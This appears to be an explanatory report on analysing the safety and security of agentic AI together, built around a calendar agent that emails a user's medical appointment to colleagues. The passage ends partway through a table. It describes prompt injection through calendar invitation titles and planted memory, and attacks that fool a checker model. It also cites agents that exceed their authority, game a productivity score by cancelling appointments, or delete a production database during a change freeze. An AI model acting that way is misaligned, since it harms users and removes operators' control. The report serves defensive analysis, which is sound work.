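# Analysing the safety and security of agentic AI systems together, from concept to retirement

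## What safety analysis and security analysis each look for

An agentic AI system is a model together with the tools, memory, permissions and software it uses to plan and act in several steps. Such a system may cause harm because the model makes a mistake, someone deliberately attacks the system, or an agent uses its permissions for something nobody authorised. Safety analysis looks for ways a system can injure people or destroy something they value, and its older methods assume that nobody intends the harm. Security analysis looks for ways an adversary can cause the harm. Specialists have mostly practised the two separately, with different diagrams and vocabularies. That separation is awkward for agents because a single harmful act can be both a safety problem and a security problem.

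*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) builds its argument around a calendar agent that discloses private medical information without any attacker being involved. The agent resolves scheduling conflicts with three tools, which list events, change an event and send email. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, from 12 to 1 the next day. It clashes with a one-hour work meeting, so the agent offers to move the meeting to 3 o'clock, and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues about the change and reveals details of the appointment, including the reason for it.

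Now suppose that a stranger had sent the user an invitation and used its title to instruct the agent to explain every change of plan in full. The agent reads that title with the same tool it uses for the user's own entries, and the email it sends could be word for word the same. This is prompt injection, in which the model treats text in an agent's input as an instruction. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) demonstrated attacks through calendar invitations against Google's Gemini-powered assistant.

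Some harmful cases involve neither an attack nor a malfunction. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an agent to plan the day efficiently. The agent cancels a doctor's appointment and family events to improve a productivity score. Nobody tricked the agent, and it roughly followed the wording of the request.

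### What makes a system agentic

Four features separate an agent from a chatbot, and each changes how harm comes about.

Planning means that the model picks the next step. In each round it decides whether to call a tool, and the tool's result becomes part of its input for the next round. Errors can carry over in the same way. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hallucination, a confident invention by the model, that leads to a wrong tool call and then influences later steps. Tools also let the model's output have effects outside the conversation. A chatbot that mentioned the appointment would have shown the user a tactless sentence, but the agent sent it to the office.

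Memory is whatever the agent keeps between steps or sessions. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) lists it among the differences between agents and conversational systems. Memory gives an attacker more time. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) notes that text planted in long-term memory can influence a later session.

Permissions limit the damage from both errors and attacks. Van hamme and colleagues analysed a deployment of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, by a developer who runs a booking platform. In one scenario, the developer makes a routine request and the model writes a database update without the clause that specifies which records to change. The command corrupts customers' bookings and triggers mistaken refunds. A read-only database account would have prevented this accident, as well as an attack aimed at the same result.

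### Losses, hazards, threats and vulnerabilities

The definitions of loss and hazard below follow the *STPA Handbook*, and those of threat and vulnerability follow Ghosh and colleagues. The handbook explains System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts look for harmful commands in a system's control loops and then for the causes of those commands.

| Term | Meaning | In the calendar case |
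|---|---|---|
| Loss | An outcome that the people affected find unacceptable | A colleague learns about the user's medical treatment |
| Hazard | A state of the system that leads to a loss when outside conditions are bad enough | An outgoing email contains private details that its recipient has no right to see |
| Threat | An adversary's aim against the system | A stranger wants to expose the user |
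| Vulnerability | A weakness that an adversary, or an error, can turn into harm | Any text in an event title can influence what the agent writes |
| Safety | The absence of unacceptable harm from the system's behaviour | No email exposes the user, whatever the cause |
| Security | Protection of the system and its assets against people or programs that act against it on purpose | Strangers cannot steer the agent through invitations |

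The handbook's definition of a loss expressly includes a leak of sensitive information, which may surprise readers who associate safety engineering with crashes and explosions. The medical email therefore belongs in a safety analysis from the start.

A hazard can occur without causing a loss. In the handbook's example of a nuclear plant, the release of radioactive material is the hazard because engineers can control it, while the wind and the nearby city are outside conditions because engineers cannot control them. Likewise, the designer of a calendar agent can control what goes into an email but not whether a colleague reads it. If the email goes to an address that no longer works, the hazard has occurred but the loss has not.

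The handbook also warns against including causes in hazards. "Brake failure" and a distracted operator, for example, are causes. By the same rule, so are "the model hallucinated" and "an attacker planted an instruction". The hazard in the table mentions neither, so analysts can start from it to search for accidents and attacks together.

"Threat" is used less consistently. Ghosh and colleagues use it only for adversaries. Van hamme and colleagues adapt a risk-assessment guide from NIST, the US standards institute, and list accidental causes among their "threat sources", alongside competitors and hostile states. They then keep only the sources that have a credible motivation and a way in. These criteria suit accidents badly, although a later step estimates the likelihood of accidents separately. Readers comparing two threat assessments should check which meaning each one uses.

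### Two working traditions

The best-known tool in the safety tradition is the fault tree. It starts from one unwanted event, such as "private details leave by email", and works down through AND and OR gates to the component failures that could produce it. An AND gate needs all of its inputs to occur, while an OR gate needs only one. If analysts know how often the components fail, they can compute the probability of the unwanted event. For two independent causes, the probability at an AND gate is P(A) × P(B), and for two rare causes, the probability at an OR gate is roughly P(A) + P(B). A failure-mode table works in the opposite direction, listing the ways each component can fail and how each failure affects the whole system. Both methods rank the failures, or combinations of failures, that matter most, so engineers can see where to add a spare part or a barrier. Analysts using either method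 assume that the design is sound as long as its parts work, and that failures happen by chance.

The assumption that the design is sound does not hold in many accidents. The handbook describes a flight simulator whose brake pedals broke, although the real aircraft's pedals did not. The simulator's software did not reproduce the small dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop. Without that cue, pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. A failure-mode table would point an engineer to the pedal, and perhaps to strengthening it, but the handbook recommends fixing the software. The calendar agent is similar. The calendar returned the right events and the mail tool delivered the right message, and the harm came from the path between them.

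An attack tree looks much the same, but its root is an attacker's goal. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of a safe, which an attacker can open by picking the lock, cutting the door, learning the combination, or tampering with the installation. Analysts break each route down further and assign a cost to every leaf. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches. In Schneier's figures, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. Raising that person's pay until the bribe costs $80,000 makes a different attack the cheapest, at $60,000. The tree therefore shows the cheapest attack and the effect of each countermeasure. The method assumes that the analyst can estimate the adversary's skill, money and appetite for risk.

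Security engineers often find the branches with a threat model, a map of the system's components and data flows that they search for openings. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) does this for a healthcare system with STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Its analysts drew eight trust boundaries, lines between zones with different privileges. They treated every flow across a boundary as a possible attack path and assumed flows within a boundary were secure.

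Safety analysis and security analysis each miss risks that the other is good at finding, and the arithmetic of the trees shows why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent leaks private details in 1 email out of 1,000, and that a second model, which checks outgoing mail, misses 1 leak in 100. A fault tree multiplies these rates to get 1 undetected leak per 100,000 emails. Those odds don't apply to an attacker who finds one wording that fools both models, and who can then reuse it. Doshi and colleagues similarly point out that safeguards that rely on models raise the chance of catching an attack, but that a persistent attacker may need to succeed only once.

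An attack tree has the opposite weakness. It starts from an attacker's goal, and the accidental email has none, so nothing prompts the analyst to include it. The boundary rule does not help much either, because the title of the medical appointment passes from the user's own calendar to the user's own agent, inside any sensible boundary, and looks harmless until it appears in the outgoing email. Van hamme and colleagues conclude from their database scenario that accidental causes need the same rigour as adversarial ones once a system can act by itself. That seems right, and it is notable coming from security researchers.

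### Where recent authors draw the line

If both traditions have to cover the same agent, somebody must decide what "safety" and "security" each include, and recent authors decide it differently.

Ghosh and colleagues define safety as the prevention of unacceptable outcomes for people, organisations or society, "whether accidental or adversarial". They treat security, which protects the system and its assets against adversaries, as one part of safety. Every security failure that hurts someone is therefore also a safety failure, while a harmful mistake with no adversary is only a safety failure. They don't use these definitions consistently. Earlier in the paper they define safety more narrowly, focusing on harmful content, bias and hallucination, and later they say they will use the two terms interchangeably.

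In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) treat AI security and AI safety as complementary dimensions of one risk framework, with neither a subset of the other. AI security protects systems from unauthorised use, attacks on availability and loss of integrity, and keeps them accountable. AI safety helps ensure that they behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and in line with human values.

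Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent: safety deals with unintended harm and security with deliberate attack. They defend the distinction with an analogy from message transmission. A checksum, a short number computed from a message, reveals whether noise on the line has altered it. But an adversary can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, so protecting against one requires a code that depends on a secret key. Although the damage to the message may be identical in both cases, the remedy differs, and Lin and colleagues worry that using "safety" loosely leads people to choose the wrong one.

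Leveson (2020), who developed the accident model behind STPA, argues that definitions are man-made and should be chosen by how well they help to solve the problem. She proposes an inclusive definition that combines safety and security. Rising and Leveson (2018) had earlier described safety as freedom from "undesired and unplanned loss events". Whether that covers attacks depends on how "unplanned" is read, because an attack is unplanned only from the victim's side.

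The medical email shows how these choices affect an organisation. None of the papers assigns such cases to teams, so this is an inference from their definitions. Suppose the email has gone out, the user has complained, and someone has to handle the case.

Under the NVIDIA and Lakera definition, a harmful outcome is a safety case even before anyone knows its cause. If investigators later find a planted instruction in the logs, the security team also has work to do, but whoever is responsible for safety is still responsible for the outcome.

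Cisco's framework lists attack techniques, such as prompt injection, separately from harmful content, such as exposure of protected health information. The planted version of the email has an entry on both lists, so two teams might claim it, or each might leave it to the other. The innocent version has only the content entry, which is under the heading "Privacy Attacks" even though the exposure is accidental. Chang and colleagues recommend tests that combine attack techniques with types of harmful content, which would cover the planted email but not the innocent one.

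If intent separates safety from security, which team owns a case depends on whether someone caused the problem deliberately, and nobody knows that when the complaint arrives. The safety team would investigate, find a strange invitation in the calendar, and then hand the case to the security team.

The umbrella definition works best for finding causes, because an analyst can list the loss without first deciding who is to blame. The distinction by intent becomes useful later, when someone has to choose a remedy and judge whether it would still work against an opponent who adapts. A rule that keeps private event details out of emails to people who are not attending would stop both versions of the medical email, while a detector for planted instructions would stop only one.

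### The stages of a system's life

Causes also arise at different times. Chang and colleagues observe that data poisoning, the corruption of a model's training data, happens during training, while prompt injection threatens a system already in use. Their lifecycle runs from data collection through training, deployment and operation to incident response. It leaves out the decision to build the system and the system's retirement. Both matter for an agent, because the decision to let software write to colleagues comes before any data collection, and an abandoned agent may still have a working key to the mailbox. Eight stages cover the full span from concept to retirement.

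| Stage | What happens | A question for the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | The owner decides what the agent is for and which losses count | Should it write to colleagues at all? |
| Model choice and training | The team picks a model and may train it further | Where did the training data come from? |
| Design and integration | Developers connect tools, memory and permissions | Can text from any event reach an email? |
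| Testing | Testers look for harmful behaviour, with and without an attacker | Do the tests include private appointments as well as hostile invitations? |
| Release | Someone accepts the remaining risk and gives users access | Who signs, and on what evidence? |
| Operation | The agent handles real calendars and real strangers | Would anyone notice a leak? |
| Change | The team replaces the model or alters a tool or permission | Does the earlier analysis still hold? |
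| Retirement | The owner withdraws the agent | Who revokes its access and deletes its memory? |

A system rarely passes through these stages once and in order. The calendar agent returns to testing when its model is updated and to design when it gets a new tool, often while people are still using the old version of the agent.

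## Choosing one process, two linked processes or two separate ones

An organisation that analyses an agent at several stages of its life has to decide whether to run one analysis or two at each stage. There are precedents for three arrangements. The organisation can run one joint analysis, with a single set of losses and a single model of the system. It can run separate safety and security analyses, with the two teams exchanging results at fixed points. Or the teams can work separately and share only a list of risks, so that they at least use the same names for them.

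### Precedents in industry

STPA-Sec is a joint analysis that extends STPA by adding deliberate causes to accidental ones. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, proposed it for mixed teams of security, operations and subject experts. Yu et al. (2021), in *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, list later applications to a gas turbine, small reconnaissance drones and autonomous mining systems.

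Oil, gas and chemical companies use two linked analyses, one for safety and one for security. In a hazard and operability study, a workshop team goes through a plant section by section and asks what would happen if a flow, temperature or pressure differed from its intended value. In the cyber version, staff from operations, engineering, IT and health and safety meet to go through each zone of the control network and each connection between zones, asking what an intruder could cause. They record credible threats and existing countermeasures, and score them on the company's usual risk matrix. A company can hold this review as a follow-up to the ordinary study, so it does not have to repeat that study for an old plant.

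Such a review works mostly in one direction, starting from consequences the safety team already knows about and looking for attacks that might cause them. An agent's developers could do the same by giving the security team a list of harmful actions, such as emailing private details, and asking which ones a stranger could trigger. They would need a second exchange to cover harms that only the security team thinks of.

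The standards for road vehicles also keep two processes and link them. ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, and its 2018 edition requires companies to maintain communication channels between functional safety and cybersecurity. ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, has its own threat analysis, in which analysts rate an attack's possible damage to safety, finances, operations and privacy. They take the safety rating from the severity scale in ISO 26262. Some car engineers go further and use SAHARA, which *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) describes as a combination of the automotive hazard and risk assessment with the STRIDE checklist of threats.

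Aviation has traditionally kept safety and security apart. Wipf (2020), an air-navigation consultant, traces this to the International Civil Aviation Organization, which defines the two in different documents. Police and airports handle security, while airlines and air-navigation services handle safety. Wipf illustrates the problem with rescue helicopters, which often rely on satellite signals alone for their position in poor visibility. A traditional safety assessment covers human performance when equipment fails, while a security assessment has to cover an attacker who drowns out the signal, rebroadcasts it with a delay, or transmits a convincing fake. In all of these cases the pilot has no reliable position, but neither assessment alone shows how likely that is.

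A shared list of risks can reduce the drawbacks of such a split. The taxonomy that Chang and colleagues published for Cisco in December 2025 has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques, 112 subtechniques and 25 categories of harmful content. Nine months later, Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* added an objective for failures in which no outside instruction misleads the agent, such as exceeding its authority, drifting to another goal or gaming the measure of its success. One of Cisco's examples is a coding agent that deleted a production database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes.

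With such a list, a safety team and a security team can tell when they are describing the same kind of event. They still have to work out how it could happen in their own system, because the taxonomy contains no model of any particular agent. The labels also depend on the cause. Under the new version, an agent that abandons its task belongs in one category if a poisoned document redirected it and in another if it drifted by itself. Cisco separates the two cases because they need different controls, but sorting by intent has the usual drawback that teams can't place an event with confidence until they know its cause.

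### The accident model behind the joint process

Young and Leveson's case for a joint process rests on the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). In STAMP, losses occur when the controls on a system do not keep its behaviour within the necessary limits, whereas in older models an accident is a chain of failures, each causing the next. A controller, which may be a person or a program, sends commands to the process it controls and receives feedback from it. To choose the right command, the controller needs an internal picture of the state of that process. If the picture is wrong, a controller in perfect working order can give a harmful command.

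Young and Leveson's main illustration is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Leveson (2020), in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, identifies the loss as damage to the centrifuges and the hazard as their spinning too fast. The constraint is that they must never exceed a maximum speed. A controller might issue the harmful command "increase speed" when the centrifuges are already at the maximum because it has false information showing a lower speed. A faulty sensor, a programming error or an attacker could produce that false information. Leveson argues that the best controls are the same whatever the cause, and suggests a mechanical speed limiter or an analogue gauge.

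In the real attack, the worm rewrote the program on the industrial controllers and issued the harmful commands itself, so it did more than deceive a sound controller with a false reading. Leveson's conclusion still holds, and this detail may even strengthen it. A mechanical limiter works whether the software is misinformed or has been replaced, whereas the attacker could have altered a speed check inside the same software.

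### Testing Young and Leveson's premises

Young and Leveson start from the claim that safety and security professionals both try to prevent losses. This holds if the list of losses is broad enough. Leveson includes damage to reputation, legal trouble and failure to complete a mission, as well as injury and broken equipment. But safety engineers are used to losses that are obvious when they happen. A security breach can continue unnoticed for months, and an intruder who only reads an agent's memory doesn't change how the agent behaves. Someone with security experience therefore needs to help write the list, or it will probably contain only the visible losses.

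They also treat safety and security as emergent properties, meaning that both depend on how the parts work together and cannot be determined by examining each part alone. For example, the calendar agent leaks the medical appointment even though its calendar and mail tools both work correctly. Yu et al. make the same point about security, noting that an attack can succeed through the interaction between components even when each one is secure. However, many security flaws are in a single component, such as an outdated software library or a password in a public file, so the parts still need to be checked alongside an analysis of the whole system.

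The next premise is that designers should prevent a harmful event whoever causes it. Young and Leveson argue for this because investigators may never learn whether the person behind an event meant harm. Leveson goes further and calls intent irrelevant to safety engineering when the consequences are the same. That seems right for deciding what must not happen, but it is wrong for estimating how often it will happen. Blokland and Reniers, writing in the same volume as Leveson, point out that accidents repeat and so leave statistics engineers can learn from. Adversaries keep inventing new tactics, which makes past frequencies a poor guide. Blokland and Reniers conclude that security needs other tools for judging risk, such as game theory, which models how each side responds to the other.

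Young and Leveson argue that defenders should start with what they control. A company can change its own design but has little influence over who attacks it, and closing one weakness may stop many threats, including some that nobody has thought of. Yu et al. compare this to reinforcing a castle's walls, whoever the enemy is. The comparison suits an agent's permissions well. If the calendar agent can send email only to people who are attending the event, the rule works however cleverly an attacker words an invitation.

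It suits the model less well, because the company that deploys an agent often buys the model from another company and cannot repair it. "Text in an event title can influence what the agent writes" is a single weakness, but it has many possible uses and no complete fix. The defender has to decide which uses to block first, and that requires some idea of what attackers want and can do. Young and Leveson do not deny this. They postpone the study of threats until the team understands the system, and they object to analysts who start with threats.

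They conclude from these premises that the two analyses can share every step until the analysts look for causes. Leveson demonstrates this on an aircraft's automatic brakes. In the example, the brakes do not engage on landing because the brake controller has no signal that the aircraft has touched down. Accidental causes include wheels that skim over a wet runway, a delayed signal and a broken sensor. To cover security, the analyst asks how an adversary could inject, fake, alter, intercept or read the same information. The answers add faked wheel-speed data, a blocked signal and a deliberate power cut to the sensors to the list of causes, without changing the earlier steps of the analysis.

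The conclusion depends on the diagram being complete enough for both safety and security analysis. An aircraft's brakes are a favourable example, since nearly everything an attacker could do to them matters only because it affects braking. But an agent that handles medical appointments, contracts and passwords has many secrets an attacker would want for their own sake.

### Sharing a model without sharing the defences

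A team may use a common model of the system for safety and security and still need different defences against accidents and attacks. In an example from Lin and colleagues, Alice sends Bob a message m with a checksum CRC(m), which lets him detect errors caused by noise on the line. An adversary, Eve, can defeat the checksum by sending her own message m′ with CRC(m′). A message authentication code, MAC(m, k), stops her because computing it requires a secret key k that only Alice and Bob have.

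This example supports a joint analysis up to the last step, although it is usually used to argue for keeping safety and security apart. Whether noise or Eve altered the message, the loss is that Bob acts on it, the constraint is that he must reject it, and the diagram has the same sender, channel and receiver. Only the choice of mechanism depends on intent. Even there, the authentication code detects noise as well as tampering, although Alice and Bob now have to manage a key. It cannot repair a damaged message, so on a bad line Alice may also want an error-correcting code, which would not protect against Eve.

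The table applies the same test to the report's other examples. The judgements about the calendar agent are inferences from how each defence works.

| Constraint | Defence | Against accidents | Against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob rejects altered messages | Checksum | Works | Fails, because Eve recomputes it |
| Bob rejects altered messages | Authentication code | Works | Works while the key stays secret |
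| Centrifuges stay below a maximum speed | Mechanical limiter | Works | Works unless the attacker can reach the machine |
| No private details go to people who are not attending | Fixed rule that removes event details from such emails | Works | Works unless the attacker can change the rule or the guest list |
| No private details go to people who are not attending | Second model that reads outgoing mail | Catches most leaks | Weak against wording that the attacker has refined by trial |
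| No private details go to people who are not attending | Detector for planted instructions | Does nothing | Catches known patterns |

The defences that work in both columns set a fixed limit on what the system can do. Most of those that work in only one column try to recognise something, and recognition depends on the sender's intent. If all the defences listed beside a constraint rely on recognition, the analyst has good reason to ask for a fixed limit.

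Defences against accidents and defences against attacks also affect each other. Lin and colleagues describe a cycle in which developers patch an unsafe tendency in a model and unintentionally create a new way around its protection against prompt injection. Two teams that never see each other's changes would be slow to notice this.

### Objections from security researchers

*Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis* (Schmittner, Ma and Puschner, 2016) applied STPA-Sec to the battery management system of a hybrid vehicle and identified several limitations. Yu et al. summarise them: the method lacks guidance on deliberate causes such as attacks, its diagram omits data exchanges that are not directly connected to process control, and it covers properties such as confidentiality poorly.

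In Yu et al.'s example of a water-cooling system, an STPA-Sec analyst asks when the command "increase the water flow" would be harmful. Yu et al. say the method does not lead the analyst to examine the channel that carries the command. In their example of a vehicle's software update, the commands are requests and responses. Someone who secretly reads the data changes neither, so the analyst has nothing in the diagram to examine.

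Leveson's brake example addresses part of this. It includes an adversary who injects a command into the braking system and one who blocks a sensor's signal, so an analyst who follows it does examine the channels. Her method's question about adversaries mentions disclosure, but every hostile cause she then lists is a way to stop the aircraft from braking properly, not a leak. The example therefore gives analysts little practice in using the question to find leaks.

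Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019), in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, measured on a small scale what STPA and STPA-Sec can miss. They had already analysed the Revolt, a three-metre model of an autonomous cargo ship, with both methods. They then added five established ways of modelling threats, one at a time, and counted the new threats that each revealed. A data-flow diagram, which shows where data enters, moves and is stored, revealed five, most of which concerned missing encryption. Misuse cases, which describe how someone might abuse each function, revealed two. An attack tree and a business-process diagram each revealed one, and a model of social dependencies revealed none.

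They also reversed the usual order and did the security analysis before the safety analysis. This time their diagram included data links with no direct role in steering the boat, such as its 4G connection. They identified four further needs for secure communication and concluded that starting with security reveals more safety risks. The result is suggestive, but either the more detailed diagram or the researchers' earlier study of the same boat could explain the additional findings instead. The counts from the first experiment are easier to interpret, although they too come from one boat.

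One reply to these criticisms is that STPA-Sec was never meant to work alone. Young and Leveson say that it augments traditional security approaches, and a presentation at INCOSE (2021), the systems engineers' society, describes its purpose as finding security requirements during the conceptual stage. The organisation may not have chosen an encryption scheme by then, so its absence is hardly a fault in the analysis. This defence works only if the organisation carries out the detailed threat modelling later.

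Another reply is that STAMP can deal with stolen information. *Cyber Safety* (Van Eikema Hommes, Salim and colleagues, 2015) applied STAMP's method for investigating past losses to the data breach at the retailer TJX. This shows that the theory can describe such a theft, but not that analysts would have anticipated it, because an investigator already knows what was lost.

Leveson replies more broadly that the critics' own field is too narrow, because security specialists concentrate on protecting information and neglect losses such as a power cut or a failed space mission. She is right about the imbalance, but a method that corrects it by overlooking information would leave an equally large gap.

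The comparative evidence is inconclusive. Leveson states that about a hundred comparisons have all favoured the system-theoretic approaches, but her chapter does not present them individually, and she created the approach. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* reports a more mixed result from Wei and Madnick, who analysed wireless software updates for cars with STPA-Sec and with CHASSIS, a rival joint method built on misuse cases and sequence diagrams. STPA-Sec identified more hazards, but CHASSIS was better suited to following information through its life cycle, which is consistent with what the critics say.

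For agents, the objection about data is weaker for commands but stronger for stored copies of the data. A centrifuge command is a number, but the calendar agent's command to send an email contains the text that may be confidential, so an analyst who examines that command will find the leak without a separate diagram. The same text may also be in the agent's logs, its long-term memory and the records of the company that runs the model. Those copies accompany no command, so a control diagram has no arrow that leads an analyst to them.

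Yu et al. propose closing the gap by replacing the control diagram with a data-flow diagram and keeping the rest of the STPA framework. They tried this on a digital car key and found that it identified information-related problems more directly. Torkildson et al. keep both diagrams. They recommend one data-flow analysis before STPA and another when looking for the causes of each harmful command. Keeping both diagrams seems better for agents, because they act as well as store secrets.

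### Combined trees and SAFE

Analysts can also use methods other than STPA-Sec to analyse accidents and attacks together. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) surveys 14 methods that use a formal model, half of which combine fault trees with attack trees. In the simplest combination, analysts draw a fault tree and attach an attack tree to a leaf to show how someone could cause that failure on purpose. Other versions mix failures and attack steps freely in one tree, or record the required order of attack steps and the attacker's skill and funding.

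A combined tree can reveal mixtures that neither team would list alone. Suppose that private details leave the calendar agent's mailbox only if something puts them into a draft and the program that checks outgoing mail does not stop them. A model error or a planted instruction could do the first. The checker could overlook the details, or it could be out of service. The tree then has four minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events that produce the leak:

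- a model error, and the checker overlooks it
- a model error while the checker is out of service
- a planted instruction, and the checker overlooks the result
- a planted instruction while the checker is out of service

The last combination requires both an attack and an ordinary breakdown. A safety team might treat the breakdown as tolerable because errors are rare, and a security team might assume the checker is always running.

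Putting numbers on such a tree is harder, because the two traditions calculate an OR gate differently. A fault tree uses the probability that at least one event happens, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). An attack tree, as Kolb and colleagues explain, uses the higher of the two attacks' probabilities. With invented success rates of 0.3 and 0.2 for two independent attacks, the fault-tree rule gives 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.06 = 0.44 and the attack-tree rule gives 0.3. The larger figure is right if the attacker tries both attacks, and the smaller one if there is time for only one, so a team that merges the trees has to choose between the two rules.

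Multiplying probabilities at an AND gate is also unreliable here, since an attacker may be able to wait until the checker is down.

Kolb and colleagues found that none of the 14 methods introduced a new construct for the interactions between safety and security or a new measure of the trade-offs between them. Most merged two existing notations. No one had published a large case study; the biggest tree in the comparison had 24 gates, and the STAMP examples had six and ten components. Kolb and colleagues also note that analysts still have to apply the STAMP-based methods by hand and need expert knowledge of the system. The survey covers work up to 2020, before language-model agents existed in their present form, so the gaps it found may have narrowed since. But agents are also harder to analyse with any tree, because the model chooses its next step while it runs and an analyst cannot draw a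 branch for every sequence it might choose.

SAFE, the Systematic Analysis of Faults and Errors, avoids some of this by starting from effects. In *SAFE and Secure*, Procter, Vasserman and Hatcliff (2017) classify errors by their effects on a component, separately from their causes. They combine a model of an adversary's abilities, long used in security research, with the fault and error categories of hazard analysis. For the calendar agent, the analyst would ask what happens if the list of events arrives late, incomplete or with misleading content. A software fault, a careless colleague or a stranger could each produce misleading content, but the analyst can work out the consequences for the outgoing email once.

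Procter and colleagues also have analysts write down assumptions about the system that other methods leave implicit. This is useful for agents because their designers often assume, without saying so, that calendar entries come from people the user trusts. SAFE's drawback is that analysts must describe each component's errors in advance. That is easy for a calendar tool, whose output is a list of events, but much harder for a model whose output can be any text.

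### Criteria for choosing

The most useful first check is whether accidents and attacks involve the same components. A team can list the five or six worst accidents and the five or six worst attacks it can think of, then mark which components each passes through. In the calendar agent, nearly all of them pass through the same model, the same two or three tools and the same mailbox, so two separate teams would draw the same diagram. If the worst attacks are theft of the model itself or billing fraud, they have little in common with the agent's mistakes. The team would then learn little from a large joint diagram, and two linked analyses would take less work.

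Staff skills can rule out the arrangement that would otherwise suit an organisation best. A joint analysis needs people who can anticipate both a tired user's mistakes and a patient attacker's plans, and STPA-Sec gives too little guidance on deliberate causes to make up easily for missing security knowledge. Without a security specialist, a joint analysis will produce a full list of accidents but only a few token attacks, and the document will still look complete. An organisation in this position would do better to run the safety analysis itself and hire outsiders for a linked security review. Small companies with one or two experienced engineers may have the opposite problem and be unable to staff two processes at all.

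Attack techniques change much faster than the system they target. The losses of a calendar agent may stay the same for years, and its diagram changes when someone adds a tool or a permission. Cisco, by contrast, revised its taxonomy within nine months, merging prompt injection with jailbreaking (talking a model out of its restrictions) because experts could not agree on the boundary between them. Yu et al. argue that analyses which start from the system work better against new threats because they depend less on a catalogue of old ones. That favours a joint analysis for the losses, hazards and diagram. If new attacks appear every month, however, the security team should be able to revise the list of hostile causes without reopening the rest of the analysis.

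The remaining criterion is who may see the findings. A safety finding is most useful when everyone who builds, runs or uses the agent knows about it, but a detailed attack scenario also explains how to carry out the attack. Lin and colleagues mention this tension when discussing transparency, which helps people debug a model but may also reveal its weaknesses. An organisation that has to give its safety analysis to customers or regulators can still analyse safety and security together if it splits the record. Everyone receives the losses, hazards and constraints, including the rule that private details must not go to people not attending. Only the people who repair and test the agent receive the wording of an invitation that makes it break that rule.

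## From losses to causes: a calendar agent worked through

A joint analysis of the calendar agent can follow the four steps of STPA. Analysts list the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, look for unsafe control actions, and write causal scenarios that explain how each action could occur. An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard because the controller gives it, withholds it, mistimes it, or applies it for the wrong length of time. STPA-Sec follows the same steps and adds deliberate causes to the causal scenarios.

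Doshi and colleagues adapted the first step to agents and published part of the result. Their paper gives the three tools, two groups of people, what each group values, and two losses. It has no control structure, unsafe control actions or causal scenarios, so the ones below are inferred from its description of the agent. Nobody has checked them against running software, and another team would probably word some of them differently.

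### Step 1: losses and hazards

Analysts first agree on what to leave out. In *STPA Guide*, a manual from the Finnish research institute VTT, Berger (2024) recommends choosing a narrow case for a first attempt and recording every interaction the team leaves out. A reasonable scope here is one user, one calendar and one office, with the agent acting after each edit to the calendar. Berger also treats STPA as a worst-case method, so the analysts don't rely on existing safeguards at this stage. If the office already has a second model that screens outgoing mail, they assume it might miss everything.

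Doshi and colleagues find the losses by listing the people the agent affects, asking what each of them values, and inverting each value. The user is a direct stakeholder and the other attendees are indirect ones. For example, the user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss.

| People | What they value | Loss | In the paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Privacy | L-1: Private information reaches someone with no right to it | Yes |
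| Other attendees | Timely news of changes | L-2: An attendee learns of a change too late | Yes |
| The user and attendees | Meetings that happen when people need them | L-3: An important meeting or appointment does not take place as it should | In part |
| People who get mail from the user | Messages they can trust | L-4: Someone acts on a false or unwanted message in the user's name | No |

The paper mentions that the agent could reschedule high-priority meetings or overwrite critical events, but it doesn't define a loss for these risks. L-4 is the kind of entry a security specialist would add. An attacker who can influence what the agent writes can reach the user's colleagues through a sender they already trust, which may be more useful to the attacker than anything in the calendar.

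Berger describes hazards using a pattern from the *STPA Handbook*, naming the part of the system, then the unsafe condition, then the losses it could lead to.

- H-1: An outgoing email contains private details that its recipient has no right to see [L-1].
- H-2: The calendar shows a different time from the one that attendees know [L-2, L-3].
- H-3: An event that someone needs has the wrong time or the wrong details [L-3].
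- H-4: An email in the user's name is false, or goes to people it does not concern [L-4].

H-1 restates the paper's example of harmful behaviour, private information in an email, as a system state. The other three hazards are new.

Berger counts intentional misuse, along with natural disasters, among things typically beyond a designer's control. This advice needs care in a joint analysis. The designer of a calendar agent cannot stop hostile invitations but does decide what the agent can do after reading one, so H-1 stays on the list.

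Each hazard can be turned into a constraint with little extra work. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to advanced AI systems, derives its constraints by inverting the hazards. H-1 becomes "an outgoing email must not contain private details that its recipient has no right to see". Software cannot yet enforce this constraint, because it does not define "private" or "right", but the analysts can use it to decide what to look for in the remaining steps.

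### Step 2: the control structure

A control structure is drawn in order of authority, with the most at the top. Commands run down the page, feedback runs up, and input from outside the structure comes in from the side. For the calendar agent, the operator (whoever runs the agent, perhaps the IT department) is at the top, followed by the user, the agent, and then the calendar and the mail service. In control terms, `list_events` is a sensor, and `update_event` and `send_email` are actuators.

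| Link | Command | Feedback | What the feedback may leave out |
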